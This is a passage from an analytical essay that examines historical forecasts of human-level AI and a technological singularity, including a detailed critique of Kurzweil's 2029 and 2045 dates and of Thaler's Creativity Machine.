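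If chips, energy or the laws of physics cap capability at some maximum *M*, the hyperbolic equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = *kx*²(1 − *x*/*M*). Growth starts out nearly hyperbolic, then levels off as capability approaches *M*. A minimum time for each round of improvement has a similar effect, because the intervals between rounds can no longer shrink towards zero. *M* may still be far above the human level.

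In an afterthought, Solomonoff wrote that he might have set the cost of brain-equivalent hardware too low by a factor of 3 to 10. At the rate of progress he assumed, that would delay the date by 6 to 13 years. He thought a second error would cancel the first, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas much better than separate scientists can. He gave no measurement to support this claim of increasing returns.

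### Vinge's range

Vinge presented his 1993 paper at a symposium that NASA's *Vision 21* describes as an attempt to stimulate the thinking that space exploration would require over the next thousand years. He and the roboticist Hans Moravec were keynote speakers, and Vinge used Moravec's estimate of when computers would match the brain's processing power.

Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The science writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge added dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The dates make the prediction checkable, though "surprised" could mean he saw a one in ten or a one in a hundred chance of the event falling outside that range.

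Vinge based the range mainly on the steady improvement of hardware, and he reported that experts disagreed widely about how much computing power the brain has. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, some participants believed the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that parity was 10 to 40 years off. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computers double in power every two years, the smaller gap closes in about 20 years and the larger in about 66, well past 2030. Vinge thought that with the larger gap the singularity might never come, because hardware progress would stall first.

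Vinge still found the range reasonable when he annotated the paper in 2003 (*Technological Singularity*, Vinge 2013). But he added what he considered the strongest argument against a singularity, that programmers may be unable to organise powerful hardware into a superhuman mind. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Under this law, the exponential hardware trend he relied on would produce only slow, steady, linear progress in software, and he offered no evidence against the law. His list of essays, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, includes a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

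### De Garis's artilects

Hugo de Garis predicted a political conflict over intelligent machines. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) called these machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. He expected computers to have as many artificial neurons as the human brain has real ones, and thought AI researchers would know how to use them in brainlike ways within two human generations. At 25 to 30 years per generation, that means by about 2039 to 2049. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, a companion article for a philosophy journal, de Garis (1990) wrote of "one to two human generations" and of millions, if not billions, of artificial neurons, which is a much weaker claim about hardware.

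He was trying to build such machines himself. The online copy of that article lists his affiliation as the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a laboratory in Kyoto. The group was behind the artificial brain that Duch praised in Anchorage. According to Intelligent Systems Report, it aimed to have a billion artificial neurons controlling a life-sized robot kitten by 2001. The kitten was to walk, jump onto objects and purr when stroked. Unlike his larger prediction, which can't be checked yet, this goal could have been checked by visiting the laboratory.

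De Garis predicted in *The Artilect War*, a 2008 paper for a conference on artificial general intelligence, that a war over whether to build artilects would kill billions of people late in this century. He gave no year for the first artilect. To estimate an artilect's capacity, he first calculated that the brain processes 10¹⁶ bits a second, multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections each and 10 signals a second. The Lincoln Laboratory study had the same total. He then extended Moore's law to one bit per atom by about 2020, and calculated that a handheld device switching individual atoms could process 10⁴⁰ bits a second, a trillion trillion times as many as the brain.

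This ratio compares only how fast bits change, although de Garis called it a difference in "mental capacities". He wrote in the same paper that the best supercomputers of the day were already close to 10¹⁶ bits a second but still far from intelligent by human standards, and that neuroscience would have to supply the missing knowledge. He based his forecast of billions of deaths on a graph with three earlier points: one million dead in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Three wars chosen for their size can't establish a trend. He also cited votes he took at his lectures, where audiences split roughly evenly on whether to build artilects, but these show only that his listeners disagreed.

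In this paper, brain scientists and a growing industry improve artilects every year. De Garis predicted superhuman machines with complete assurance, but he did not describe artilects designing their successors, the step that leads to an intelligence explosion in Good's argument.

### Schmidhuber's convergence and Legg's distribution

Jürgen Schmidhuber is best known for the long short-term memory network, which he and Sepp Hochreiter published in 1997 and which was later widely used for speech and translation. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2007), he looked for a pattern in past events that converges on a singularity. He listed turning points in history at 512, 256, 128 lifetimes and so on before a final date of about 2040, counting a lifetime as 80 years. The first is the spread of modern humans from Africa. The last four fall around 1400, 1720, 1880 and 1960, close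 to the Renaissance, the early steam engine, the age of electricity and the spread of computers.

The intervals in Schmidhuber's list keep halving, as they do in hyperbolic growth, so the list contains a true mathematical singularity. Its weakness is the choice of events, since a historian looking for a turning point near 1720 can find one, but could also have found one near 1650. Schmidhuber himself raised a deeper doubt. He suggested that people may give equal space in memory to ever longer stretches of the past, so that history seems to speed up towards the present whenever someone writes the list. This might explain, he thought, why every age has had prophets of an approaching end. He attached no probability to 2040 and left the question open, so the date is more a speculation than a forecast.

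Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on defining and measuring machine intelligence, and co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. At the end of 2011 he repeated on his blog an earlier prediction of when human-level AI would arrive, assuming no disaster such as a nuclear war. The prediction was a log-normal distribution, with a mode of 2025, a mean of 2028 and a long tail towards later dates. Earlier that year he had told the blogger Alexander Kruel that he put the chance of human-level AI at 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. His predictions are much more informative than those of the other five because they show how much doubt he allowed.

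In his blog post, he also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and would be able to solve some simple new problems.

Legg's median is only for human-level machines. He told Kruel that a human team would probably be the first to scale such a system beyond the human level, and that the system might then improve itself. He said this could go very fast, or could prove impossible if extra computing power brought strongly diminishing returns in intelligence. He declined to forecast which would happen, although that question separates a singularity from ordinary progress.

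### Who was speaking, and where

| Author and year | Predicted event | Date | Stated confidence | Venue | Author's field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | Machines that cause an explosion in science | 1978 | A guess | Anthology of speculation | Statistics |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | More probable than not | *Advances in Computers*, a technical series | Statistics |
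| Solomonoff, 1985 | Machine capacity many times that of the computer science community | About 2036 on his cost figures | Infinity rejected; hundredfold growth "very likely" | *Human Systems Management*, a journal | Theory of inductive inference |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Surprised if outside the range | NASA symposium | Mathematics; science fiction |
| De Garis, 1989 | Brainlike use of brain-sized computers | Within two generations | None; "will" | *AI Magazine* | Artificial brains |
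| De Garis, 2008 | War over artilects | Late 21st century | None; "will" | Conference on general AI | Evolved neural networks |
| Schmidhuber, 2007 | Convergence of historical turning points | About 2040 | None; left as a question | Scholarly collection on computational intelligence | Neural networks |
| Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI | Median 2028 | 10%, 50% and 90% dates | Blog and online interview | Theory of machine intelligence |

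Of the six, de Garis and Schmidhuber worked mainly on neural networks when they made their predictions. De Garis introduced himself in his book *The Artilect War* as a social critic as well as a scientist. Good was a statistician with wide interests who had published on perceptrons, the early neural networks of the 1950s. Solomonoff and Legg had worked on the mathematical theory of learning. Vinge taught mathematics and wrote novels.

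Most of the predictions appeared in places that specialists read, but this is weak evidence that specialists checked them. Good made his in a paper about brain cells and meaning, where the date was incidental. A library record lists Solomonoff's article as peer reviewed, but the journal's subject was management. *AI Magazine* published de Garis's article in Vol. 10 No. 2 (1989), alongside one on the limits of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Legg published the most carefully stated forecast on a personal blog.

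The dates between 2028 and 2040 were not all reached independently. Solomonoff and Vinge both extrapolated from the falling cost of computing, and Vinge relied on Moravec's figures for the brain. Legg said in a 2023 interview that he had formed his view around 2001, after Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* persuaded him that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially. His prediction of 2028 therefore adds little independent support to Kurzweil's 2029.

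## How Kurzweil derived 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil reached 2029, his date for human-level AI, by estimating when a cheap computer would match the processing power of one human brain and then allowing about ten years for the software. He reached 2045, his date for the singularity, by comparing the computing capacity that the world would buy in a year with the capacity of all human brains combined.

Both dates depend on computing power per dollar continuing to grow at least exponentially, and on an estimate of how many calculations per second the brain performs. Kurzweil adds that affordable machines will match the brain, that brain research will supply the software, and that machine intelligence will later exceed all biological intelligence combined.

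He developed this argument over several books. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) ended with the prospect of machines matching human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge conversing by text tries to tell a machine from a person. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) added 2045, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates.

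### Computing per dollar

Kurzweil calls his theory of growth the law of accelerating returns. In his essay of the same name, Kurzweil (2001) explains that each generation of a technology helps to build the next. Engineers design chips on computers, so better computers speed up the design of chips. Cheaper computing also attracts more spending, which speeds up progress further. Every method eventually reaches its limits, and engineers then switch to another.

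His evidence was a graph of 49 calculating machines and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many calculations a second $1,000 would buy. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, which meant that growth was faster than exponential. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the end of the century. He gave the same figures in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, adding that it took 90 years to reach the first million instructions a second for $1,000, and that $1,000 machines were by then gaining another million every day.

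*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, contains the mathematical model. Let *V* be computing power per dollar and *W* the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. This gives ordinary exponential growth. He then let spending on computing grow exponentially too, at a rate *g*, so that

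d*W*/d*t* = *a*e^(*gt*)*W*, and therefore ln *W* = (*a*/*g*)e^(*gt*) + constant.

The logarithm of *W* now grows exponentially, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. *W* grows faster than any ordinary exponential but stays finite at every date. Kurzweil knew that a squared term like Solomonoff's would produce an infinity, but he rejected it because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy.

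The assumption most open to doubt is that twice the computing power always produces new knowledge twice as fast, however much engineers already know. The graph can't confirm this, because it would look much the same if companies had simply hired more engineers every year.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with growth curves, objects that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Growth usually follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens, so a forecaster can't tell from early data which curve applies. Modis also points out that an exponential curve has no "knee" where it suddenly turns steep, and that the apparent bend moves with the graph's scale. He is right about this. Kurzweil still wrote in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that the world had entered the steepening part of the curve, but his calculation of the dates doesn't depend on a knee.

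Kurzweil accepts that any single method of computing follows an S-curve. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019, but he counted it as the fifth method in a series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. When progress in one method levelled off, another took over. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he answers the comparison with rabbits that run out of food by arguing that the physical limits are far away, since a kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 10⁴² calculations a second, against 10²⁶ for all human brains together.

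This shows that physics allows much more growth, but not that a new method will arrive on time. A series of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if each one starts before the last has flattened and rises high enough to keep the pace. Four successful changes of method are encouraging, but they are a small sample.

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. That is 13.5 doublings in roughly 18 years, or one every 16 months, which agrees with the doubling time he gives elsewhere in the book. Growth continued, as he had predicted, but more slowly than his 2005 formula implied. Under that formula, computing power per dollar would have multiplied by about 220,000, and doubling every year would have multiplied it by about 260,000.

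He also reported a 1.6-trillionfold gain since 1959. Together, the two figures imply an average doubling time of about 20 months from 1959 to 2005 and 16 months since. Growth sped up a little, but by much less than the double exponential required. In 2024 Kurzweil described the long-term trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. Much of the recent gain came from graphics processors, which are still integrated circuits, rather than the nanotube circuits he had favoured as their successor.

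Kurzweil also applies his law to the whole history of life and technology, using lists of milestones that get closer together towards the present. Critics replied that anyone can produce such a pattern by choosing suitable events. Kurzweil responded by combining fifteen lists by different people, which reduces the influence of any one person's taste but can't remove a bias they all share, such as a tendency to remember recent events in more detail. Schmidhuber suspected this bias in his own list.

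Modis had pooled thirteen such lists in 2002 and found that the forecast depended on which curve he fitted. An exponential predicted ever faster change, while an S-curve predicted that change would peak within the lifetime of people born in the 1940s and then slow down. In 2021 he added that the exponential trend implied about five new milestones in the previous twenty years, but he could see none as important as the transistor or the internet. Large language models would now be an obvious candidate, so this test depends on personal judgment about as much as Kurzweil's lists do.

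The *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* makes a similar complaint about his graphs of individual technologies, and says he left out the many technologies that did not improve exponentially. Both objections weaken the claim that accelerating returns are a general law. They barely affect the 2029 and 2045 dates, since Kurzweil calculated those from the growth in computing power per dollar, which nobody disputes.

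### Matching the brain

The *hardware-parity argument* is that human-level AI will follow once affordable computers match the brain's estimated processing power. Hans Moravec, whose figures Vinge used in 1993, made it before Kurzweil. In his 1998 paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec started from the retina because researchers understood its function fairly well. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Multiplying these gives a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions a second, and expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s.

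Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of that power. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain to chess.

The weak point is the multiplication by 100,000, which assumes that the rest of the brain computes as much per gram as the retina. Merkle's *Brain limits* used a similar method but allowed for uncertainty about the number of neurons in the brain, and got a range from 10¹² to 10¹⁴.

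Kurzweil collected two more estimates of this type. Lloyd Watts built a working model of part of the auditory system and needed 10¹¹ calculations a second to locate sounds as well as a person does. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, which suggests about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A simulation at the University of Texas used 10⁸ calculations a second for 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum, and the same rate per neuron gives 10¹⁵ for 10¹¹ neurons. The agreement is reassuring, but hearing, vision and the cerebellum are among the best understood parts of the brain, and none of the estimates covers the regions that people use to plan or reason.

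In 2001 Kurzweil had counted connections instead, as the Lincoln Laboratory study did. His total was 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, because he assumed 200 per connection rather than 100. In 2005 he rounded this to 10¹⁶ and called it conservative. He allowed for 10¹⁹ if a simulation had to reproduce the complicated behaviour inside each neuron, though he thought only copying a particular person's mind would need that much detail.

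In the same book he wrote that personal computers provided more than 10⁹ calculations a second. Reaching 10¹⁶ requires a ten-million-fold increase, or about 23 doublings. That would take 23 years at one doubling a year, or 35 years at one every 18 months. The table starts from 10⁹ calculations a second for $1,000 in 2005 and shows when the same money would buy enough computing power to match the brain. The middle column of dates uses the 16-month doubling time that Kurzweil reported in 2024.

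| Brain estimate (calculations a second) | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 16 months | Every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 16.6 | 2022 | 2027 | 2030 |
| 10¹⁶ | 23.3 | 2028 | 2036 | 2040 |
| 10¹⁹ | 33.2 | 2038 | 2049 | 2055 |

Kurzweil's own dates for 10¹⁶ are all earlier than these: 2025 from his graph, 2023 from the appendix, and "around 2020" in the text. The appendix date comes from a formula that he fitted to his data, where *S* is the number of calculations a second for $1,000 in year *y*:

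*S* = 10^(6 × 3.4^((*y* − 1900)/100) − 11).

For 2005 the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁰, fifty times the 10⁹ in the text. One likely reason is that, as Kurzweil explained in 2001, his projections from 2000 onwards count the simple calculations a neural network needs, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. The higher starting point reduces the number of doublings needed by between five and six.

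He moved the date from 2025 to 2020 by arguing that chips designed for a single task could deliver a thousand times as much computing for the money, and that users could borrow the idle capacity of other computers on the internet. Specialised chips did become important for AI. The argument about borrowing is weaker, because the figure for a $1,000 computer already assumes that it runs at full speed. One user can gain by borrowing from a hundred idle machines, but their owners can't all do it at once.

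At an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied that underestimating the brain's capacity by a factor of a thousand would delay his predictions by only nine years, a factor of a million by 17 years, and a factor of a billion by 26 years. He was right that exponential growth turns enormous errors into moderate delays, but his figures assume a doubling every ten or eleven months. With a doubling every 16 months, the delays are 13, 27 and 40 years. Even Kurzweil's own figure of 26 years would have nearly doubled the 30-year wait for a prediction made in 1999 about 2029.

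### Ten years for software

Kurzweil has always agreed that fast hardware is not enough. In 2005 he expected the hardware to be available for about $1,000 by around 2020 and the software about a decade later, or roughly 2030. So the 2029 date includes a decade that he couldn't derive from the price of computing, because it depends on how quickly neuroscientists learn how the brain works.

He thought the best way to get the software was to copy the brain's design. Researchers would scan the brain in detail, work out what each region does, turn that into a program, and run it on electronics far faster than nerve cells. He expected this work to speed up because scanners were improving exponentially too. His examples of early success were Watts's auditory model and a San Diego experiment in which electronic neurons, wired to real ones from a spiny lobster, joined in their rhythm.

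In 2001 Kurzweil thought the most practical way to scan the brain was from inside, with billions of robots the size of blood cells. He expected these robots by around 2030, but he also predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The software for that machine would therefore have had to come from cruder scans.

Many neuroscientists thought Kurzweil was underestimating the problem. David Linden, who studies the brain at Johns Hopkins University, accused him of confusing collecting data with understanding. Linden accepted that the data grow exponentially, but thought insight grows more steadily. He also doubted that Kurzweil's tiny robots would have room to move around in brain tissue.

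Research on a small worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, supports Linden. John White and colleagues published a map of the connections between its 302 neurons in 1986, and three decades later researchers still could not work out the worm's behaviour from the map. A map of connections doesn't show how strong they are or how chemical signals change them. Neuroscientists also need to know the neural code, meaning which features of a cell's activity carry information. The lobster experiment shows that engineers could imitate a few cells well, but a circuit that produces a rhythm reveals little about how a brain stores a fact.

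Kurzweil's main reply is that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the genome that produces it is small. The genome contains about 800 million bytes, many of them repetitive, and he estimated that compression would reduce it to 30 to 100 million. About half of that describes the brain. A few tens of millions of bytes can't specify trillions of connections one by one, so the genome must contain general rules that cells apply over and over. The cerebellum, for instance, repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times.

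This argument works well against the view that researchers must decipher each connection separately, but it is much weaker as an argument about dates. A short design can still be very hard to discover, just as a short proof can take mathematicians centuries to find. The genome also depends on a living cell, which already contains the machinery for reading it, and the brain then learns from years of experience. Kurzweil himself estimated that experience multiplies the brain's information about a billionfold.

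Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published the best-known reply to Kurzweil, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, in 2011. Allen had founded a large brain research institute and knew how slow the work was. He and Greaves argued that human-level software would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought, which would be held back by a "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they find more special cases and need more new theory to explain them, so progress slows even when their instruments improve exponentially.

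In terms of Kurzweil's model, the brake means that knowledge grows more slowly than in proportion to itself. If the rate is proportional only to its square root, d*W*/d*t* = *c*√*W*, then

*W* = (√*W*₀ + *ct*/2)².

Knowledge now grows roughly with the square of time, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Kurzweil's data on computer prices can't rule out the same pattern in neuroscience, which is a different kind of knowledge.

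Kurzweil answered Allen within days, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He repeated his argument from the genome, and he answered the complaint that his law was not a law of physics by arguing that many reliable laws describe the combined effect of unpredictable events. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas, for example, without predicting the path of any one molecule. The comparison suits the price of computing, which has followed a regular trend for a century, but not the discovery of how thinking works, which may need a few particular ideas that nobody can predict the timing of.

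### Trained networks and the missing brain scans

Kurzweil, Allen and Greaves all expected progress to depend on understanding human thought. Developers instead built the large neural networks behind modern AI by training them on huge amounts of text and images, without scanning a brain or deciphering the neural code.

Kurzweil had also described this route. In 2001 he wrote that researchers could train massively parallel neural networks to understand language, and that computers would read on their own by the second decade of the century and could then read all the world's literature. This describes what later happened remarkably well. But he treated it as one possibility among several and called copying the brain "the most compelling scenario". By 2024 he had changed his emphasis. His history of AI in *The Singularity is Nearer* favours networks that learn from data, and he says one of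 their advantages is that their builders can solve a problem without understanding it.

The success of these networks strongly supports some parts of his argument. Training them was impractical until computing became cheap, so he was right to make the price of computing central, and Moravec was right that AI improves as researchers get faster machines. The networks also confirm Kurzweil's point that machines can share skills in a way people can't. A company can copy a trained network to any number of computers in minutes, whereas every child has to learn French from the beginning.

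The same success removes much of the reason for comparing computers with brains. The figure of 10¹⁶ was an estimate of what it would take to reproduce the functions of the brain's regions, and a network with a different design may need much more or much less. The figure also describes a brain in use, so it leaves out the very large amount of computation needed for training. Companies train their biggest networks on many thousands of chips, not on a $1,000 computer.

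Supercomputers show that the connection between hardware and human-level AI is loose. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2011, in line with Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers, but no human-level AI followed in the next few years. By 2023, according to Kurzweil, a Google system could carry out about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, more than his upper estimate for the brain. Having enough hardware evidently did not lead to the software on a fixed schedule, though it made possible the experiments that eventually produced it.

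The complexity brake has been no more accurate as a forecast about AI. Allen and Greaves may still be right about neuroscience, but researchers built capable software without the understanding of the brain that the two men considered essential. A similar slowdown could still occur if each improvement in a network needs many times more computing than the last.

### From one brain to all of them

Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 begins in the early 2030s, when he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second. He expected the world to be spending $1 trillion a year on computing by then, a billion times $1,000, so a year's purchases would provide 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations a second. He also got 10²⁶ for the human race, by multiplying 10¹⁰ people, a generous rounding, by 10¹⁶ calculations a second each. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe* he describes the biological total as practically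 fixed, so machines would soon exceed it.

He did not regard this equality as the singularity, because it would not yet profoundly expand human intelligence. By the mid-2040s, he wrote, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second. The same trillion dollars would then buy 10³⁵, a billion times the human total, so he set the date at 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument the same way and describes it as an extrapolation from hardware combined with a guess at how much computing would cause a great disruption.

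The guess strongly affects the date. With spending fixed at $1 trillion a year, the formula in Kurzweil's appendix has machines reaching a thousand times the human total in about 2034, a million times in about 2042 and a billion times in about 2049. Kurzweil's argument includes no reason for setting the threshold at a billion. Someone who thought a thousandfold lead was profound enough could use the same curve to put the singularity eleven years before Kurzweil's date.

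The book's figures are also inconsistent. A few pages before the calculation, Kurzweil wrote that $1,000 of computing would exceed all human brains by 2050, and the appendix gives 2049, as the 2001 essay did. Going from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in 2045 takes 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months. He also mentioned 10²⁰ for the early 2030s with specialised chips and borrowed capacity, which would still require a doubling about every eight months.

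The 2045 date relies on accelerating growth far more than the 2029 date does. If $1,000 bought 10⁹ calculations a second in 2005 and that number doubled every year, it would reach 10²⁶ in about 2061. At the 16-month doubling rate, it would take until about 2080, and a starting value fifty times higher would bring that 2080 date forward by only seven or eight years. Better algorithms might close part of the gap by making each calculation more useful, but Kurzweil did not include them in this estimate.

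A more basic objection, which also applies to de Garis's comparison, is that calculations per second don't measure intelligence. A thousand ordinary people are not equivalent to one person who is a thousand times as clever. Kurzweil responds that machines share what they learn, remember it accurately and work at full capacity all the time. These real advantages could make a population of machines much more effective than an equal number of people, but they don't establish how much intelligence a given amount of computing produces.

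The gap between the two dates is also a problem. Kurzweil wrote that once a computer reaches the human level it will "necessarily soar past it", and in the book's *Epilogue* (2005) he describes machine intelligence improving its own hardware and software in a rapidly accelerating cycle. If that cycle starts in 2029, computing power should soon grow faster than his formula predicts. This is the conflict Yudkowsky saw between smooth curves and an intelligence explosion. The problem goes away if the machines at first add little to what human engineers with good tools already do, but then 2029 matters less than Kurzweil suggests.

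In 2024 he kept the 2045 date but described the singularity as the point by which people, with their brains connected to computers, will have extended their minds "many millions-fold". This needs much less computing than a billion times the intelligence of the whole human race. Extending one brain a millionfold takes 10²² calculations a second, which $1,000 would buy in about 2063 at the 16-month rate from the 2005 starting point. To have this by 2045, people would have to spend far more than $1,000 each or get much more out of every calculation, and surgeons or engineers would have to find a safe way to connect the computers to the brain.

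## Thaler's claim that machines already invent

Kurzweil's dates depended on computers that did not exist yet, but Stephen Thaler claimed in the 1990s that ordinary personal computers were already inventing things. His claim can be judged without waiting for a predicted date, by checking whether other people can get the same results and whether the machine does better than simpler methods at the same job.

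### How the Creativity Machine works

The design came from experiments in which Thaler damaged neural networks to see what would happen. He published one in the journal Neural Networks in 1995. According to Imagination Engines' *Virtual Input Phenomena*, he trained a network to turn three numbers into a symmetrical pattern, then fixed all three inputs at zero and cut up to 30 per cent of the connections at random. The output changed even though the input didn't, because some of the connections he cut carried constant signals inside the network. At first the network mostly produced patterns from its training. After he cut 20 per cent of the connections, it produced a less symmetrical pattern that was not in its training.

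Thaler called this the virtual input effect, because the damaged network behaves as if someone were changing its input. Thaler (1995) illustrates it in *Death of a Gedanken Creature* with an imaginary creature that has two sensors, each reading 0 or 1. Equal readings mean food and unequal readings mean a predator. An output unit adds the two readings, subtracts 2 if a middle unit is active, and makes the creature flee if the total is above 0.5. The middle unit is active only when both sensors read 1. When food sets both sensors to 1, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the creature approaches. If the connection from the middle unit breaks, the total is 2 and the creature flees from the food.

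In this case the damage only replaces one familiar response with another. Thaler then simulated 10,000 deaths of a larger network trained on the same task, with both inputs held at ½ so that they meant nothing. The outputs included the learned values 0 and 1, but also 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. He suggested that 0.73 might stand for a slow predator that a brave creature could eat, but admitted that the creature would just be confused and would need something more to interpret the new values.

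The Creativity Machine adds a second network to do this. In Thaler's patent *Device for the autonomous generation of useful information* (1997), the first network is the "imagination engine" and the second the "alert associative center". The user trains the first on examples from some field, then removes its meaningful input and disturbs its connections. The second network, which has learned to score outputs for usefulness or beauty, evaluates what the first produces and keeps the best. It can also control the first network. Imagination Engines describes a critic that increases the disturbance to get more novel ideas and reduces it when necessary.

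Thaler's later patent, also titled *Device for the autonomous generation of useful information*, applies this to the design of a coffee mug. People rate random mug shapes on a screen for beauty and utility. One network learns to produce a shape from a pair of ratings, and the other, the critic, learns to predict the ratings from a shape. When the disturbed network produces a shape the critic scores highly enough, the device presses it into clay on a potter's wheel. In a musical version, the first network learns "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", "Daisy" and "Mary Had a Little Lamb" one note at a time, and noise makes it jump between the tunes.

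### How much disturbance is useful

A network simpler than Thaler's shows why the amount of disturbance matters. Suppose it controls a row of 20 lamps and has learned two patterns, one with the left ten lamps on and one with the right ten on. Unit A stores the first pattern and unit B the second, and only the unit with the stronger signal is active. Each unit has connections of strength 1 to the ten lamps in its pattern and strength 0 to the others. A lamp comes on if it receives more than 0.5. With the input fixed, A and B have equally strong signals, so the slightest noise determines which one is active.

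Now add to every connection a random number between −*d* and *d*, with all values equally likely. A lamp is wrong only if the noise pushes its connection past 0.5. When *d* is above 0.5, the chance of this is

*p* = (*d* − 0.5)/(2*d*).

| Disturbance *d* | Chance that a given lamp is wrong | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | Always one of the two memories |
| 0.55 | 4.5% | A memory 39% of the time, a memory with one lamp changed 38%, larger changes 23% |
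| 10 | 47.5% | Nearly random |

Suppose the critic's target is a change to one particular lamp in the active memory. This change never occurs with *d* at 0.4, but it occurs about once in 53 tries at 0.55 and about once in 440,000 at 10. Thaler therefore claimed to have beaten the "combinatorial explosion", in which a program has far too many possibilities to search. He reported the same progression with car designs. Mild noise preserved the rule that four-cylinder engines have a capacity of 1.5 to 2.5 litres, more noise produced a five-cylinder engine in that range, and too much noise produced car bodies that looked like Picasso drawings.

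The advantage disappears if the best design is not close to anything the network knows. A pattern that differs from both memories in ten lamps comes up about once in a million tries under strong noise, but only about once in 40 trillion at *d* = 0.55. The method is good at finding variations on familiar things, which covers a lot of practical invention. But it doesn't solve the search problem in general, although Thaler's wording suggests that it does.

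### What Thaler claimed from it

His best-documented example is a search for very hard materials, described in a 1996 magazine article that Imagination Engines keeps online. Thaler trained the first network on about 200 chemical formulas and the critic on the measured hardness of 200 compounds. The machine picked out cubic boron nitride and boron carbide, two known ultrahard materials absent from both networks' training data. It also proposed a form of carbon nitride and some new polymers of carbon, boron and beryllium.

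By 1998 he was claiming much more. In *The Emerging Intelligence and Its Critical Look at Us* (Thaler 1998), an essay for the Journal of Near-Death Studies, he wrote that such machines were "already outperforming their human counterparts" in designing materials and composing music. The same year he gave a talk at Wright State University called "The Beginning of the End of Science". In its company history, Imagination Engines credits the machine with 11,000 melodies in 1995 and about half a million potential chemical compounds in a project that began in 1998, though the history's dates need checking. In 2001, in San Francisco, Boston and Seoul, Thaler presented a plan to turn the internet's computers into a "World Brain" that would think freely and create.

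One claim comes very close to Good's intelligence explosion. *Computer Creativity Machine simulates the human brain* (St. Louis Post-Dispatch, 2004) reports that the Creativity Machine's first invention was a neural network that trains itself, which became the subject of Thaler's second patent. The company dates this to March 1996. If a machine had designed a better learning machine by then, it would have completed the first cycle of the self-improvement Good described. But no rapid series of further improvements followed. Either the machine contributed less than Thaler thought, or each improvement led, on average, to less than one further improvement of the same size.

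Thaler's later system, DABUS ("Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience"), joins many small networks into chains, each representing an idea and its consequences. According to Imagination Engines, when a chain includes one of certain "hot button" networks, the system releases a simulated neurotransmitter that strengthens or destroys the chain. Imagination Engines' *Stephen L. Thaler, Ph.D* presents this as the origin of feelings in the machine.

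Thaler also made predictions, but without dates. In a 1998 essay he warned that a synthetic intelligence might extinguish humanity, and asked whether people or their simulations would survive. In 2004 he told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch that he couldn't imagine a world like the one in *The Terminator*, because machines have no interest in food, land or mates. Nearly two decades later, in an interview for 1843 magazine, he called an AI takeover inevitable. Weber, in *The inventor who fell in love with his AI*, reports that Thaler considered whether Nostradamus had foreseen DABUS. These statements are hard to reconcile with one another, and much harder to test than his claims about what his machines had already done.

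### How good the evidence is

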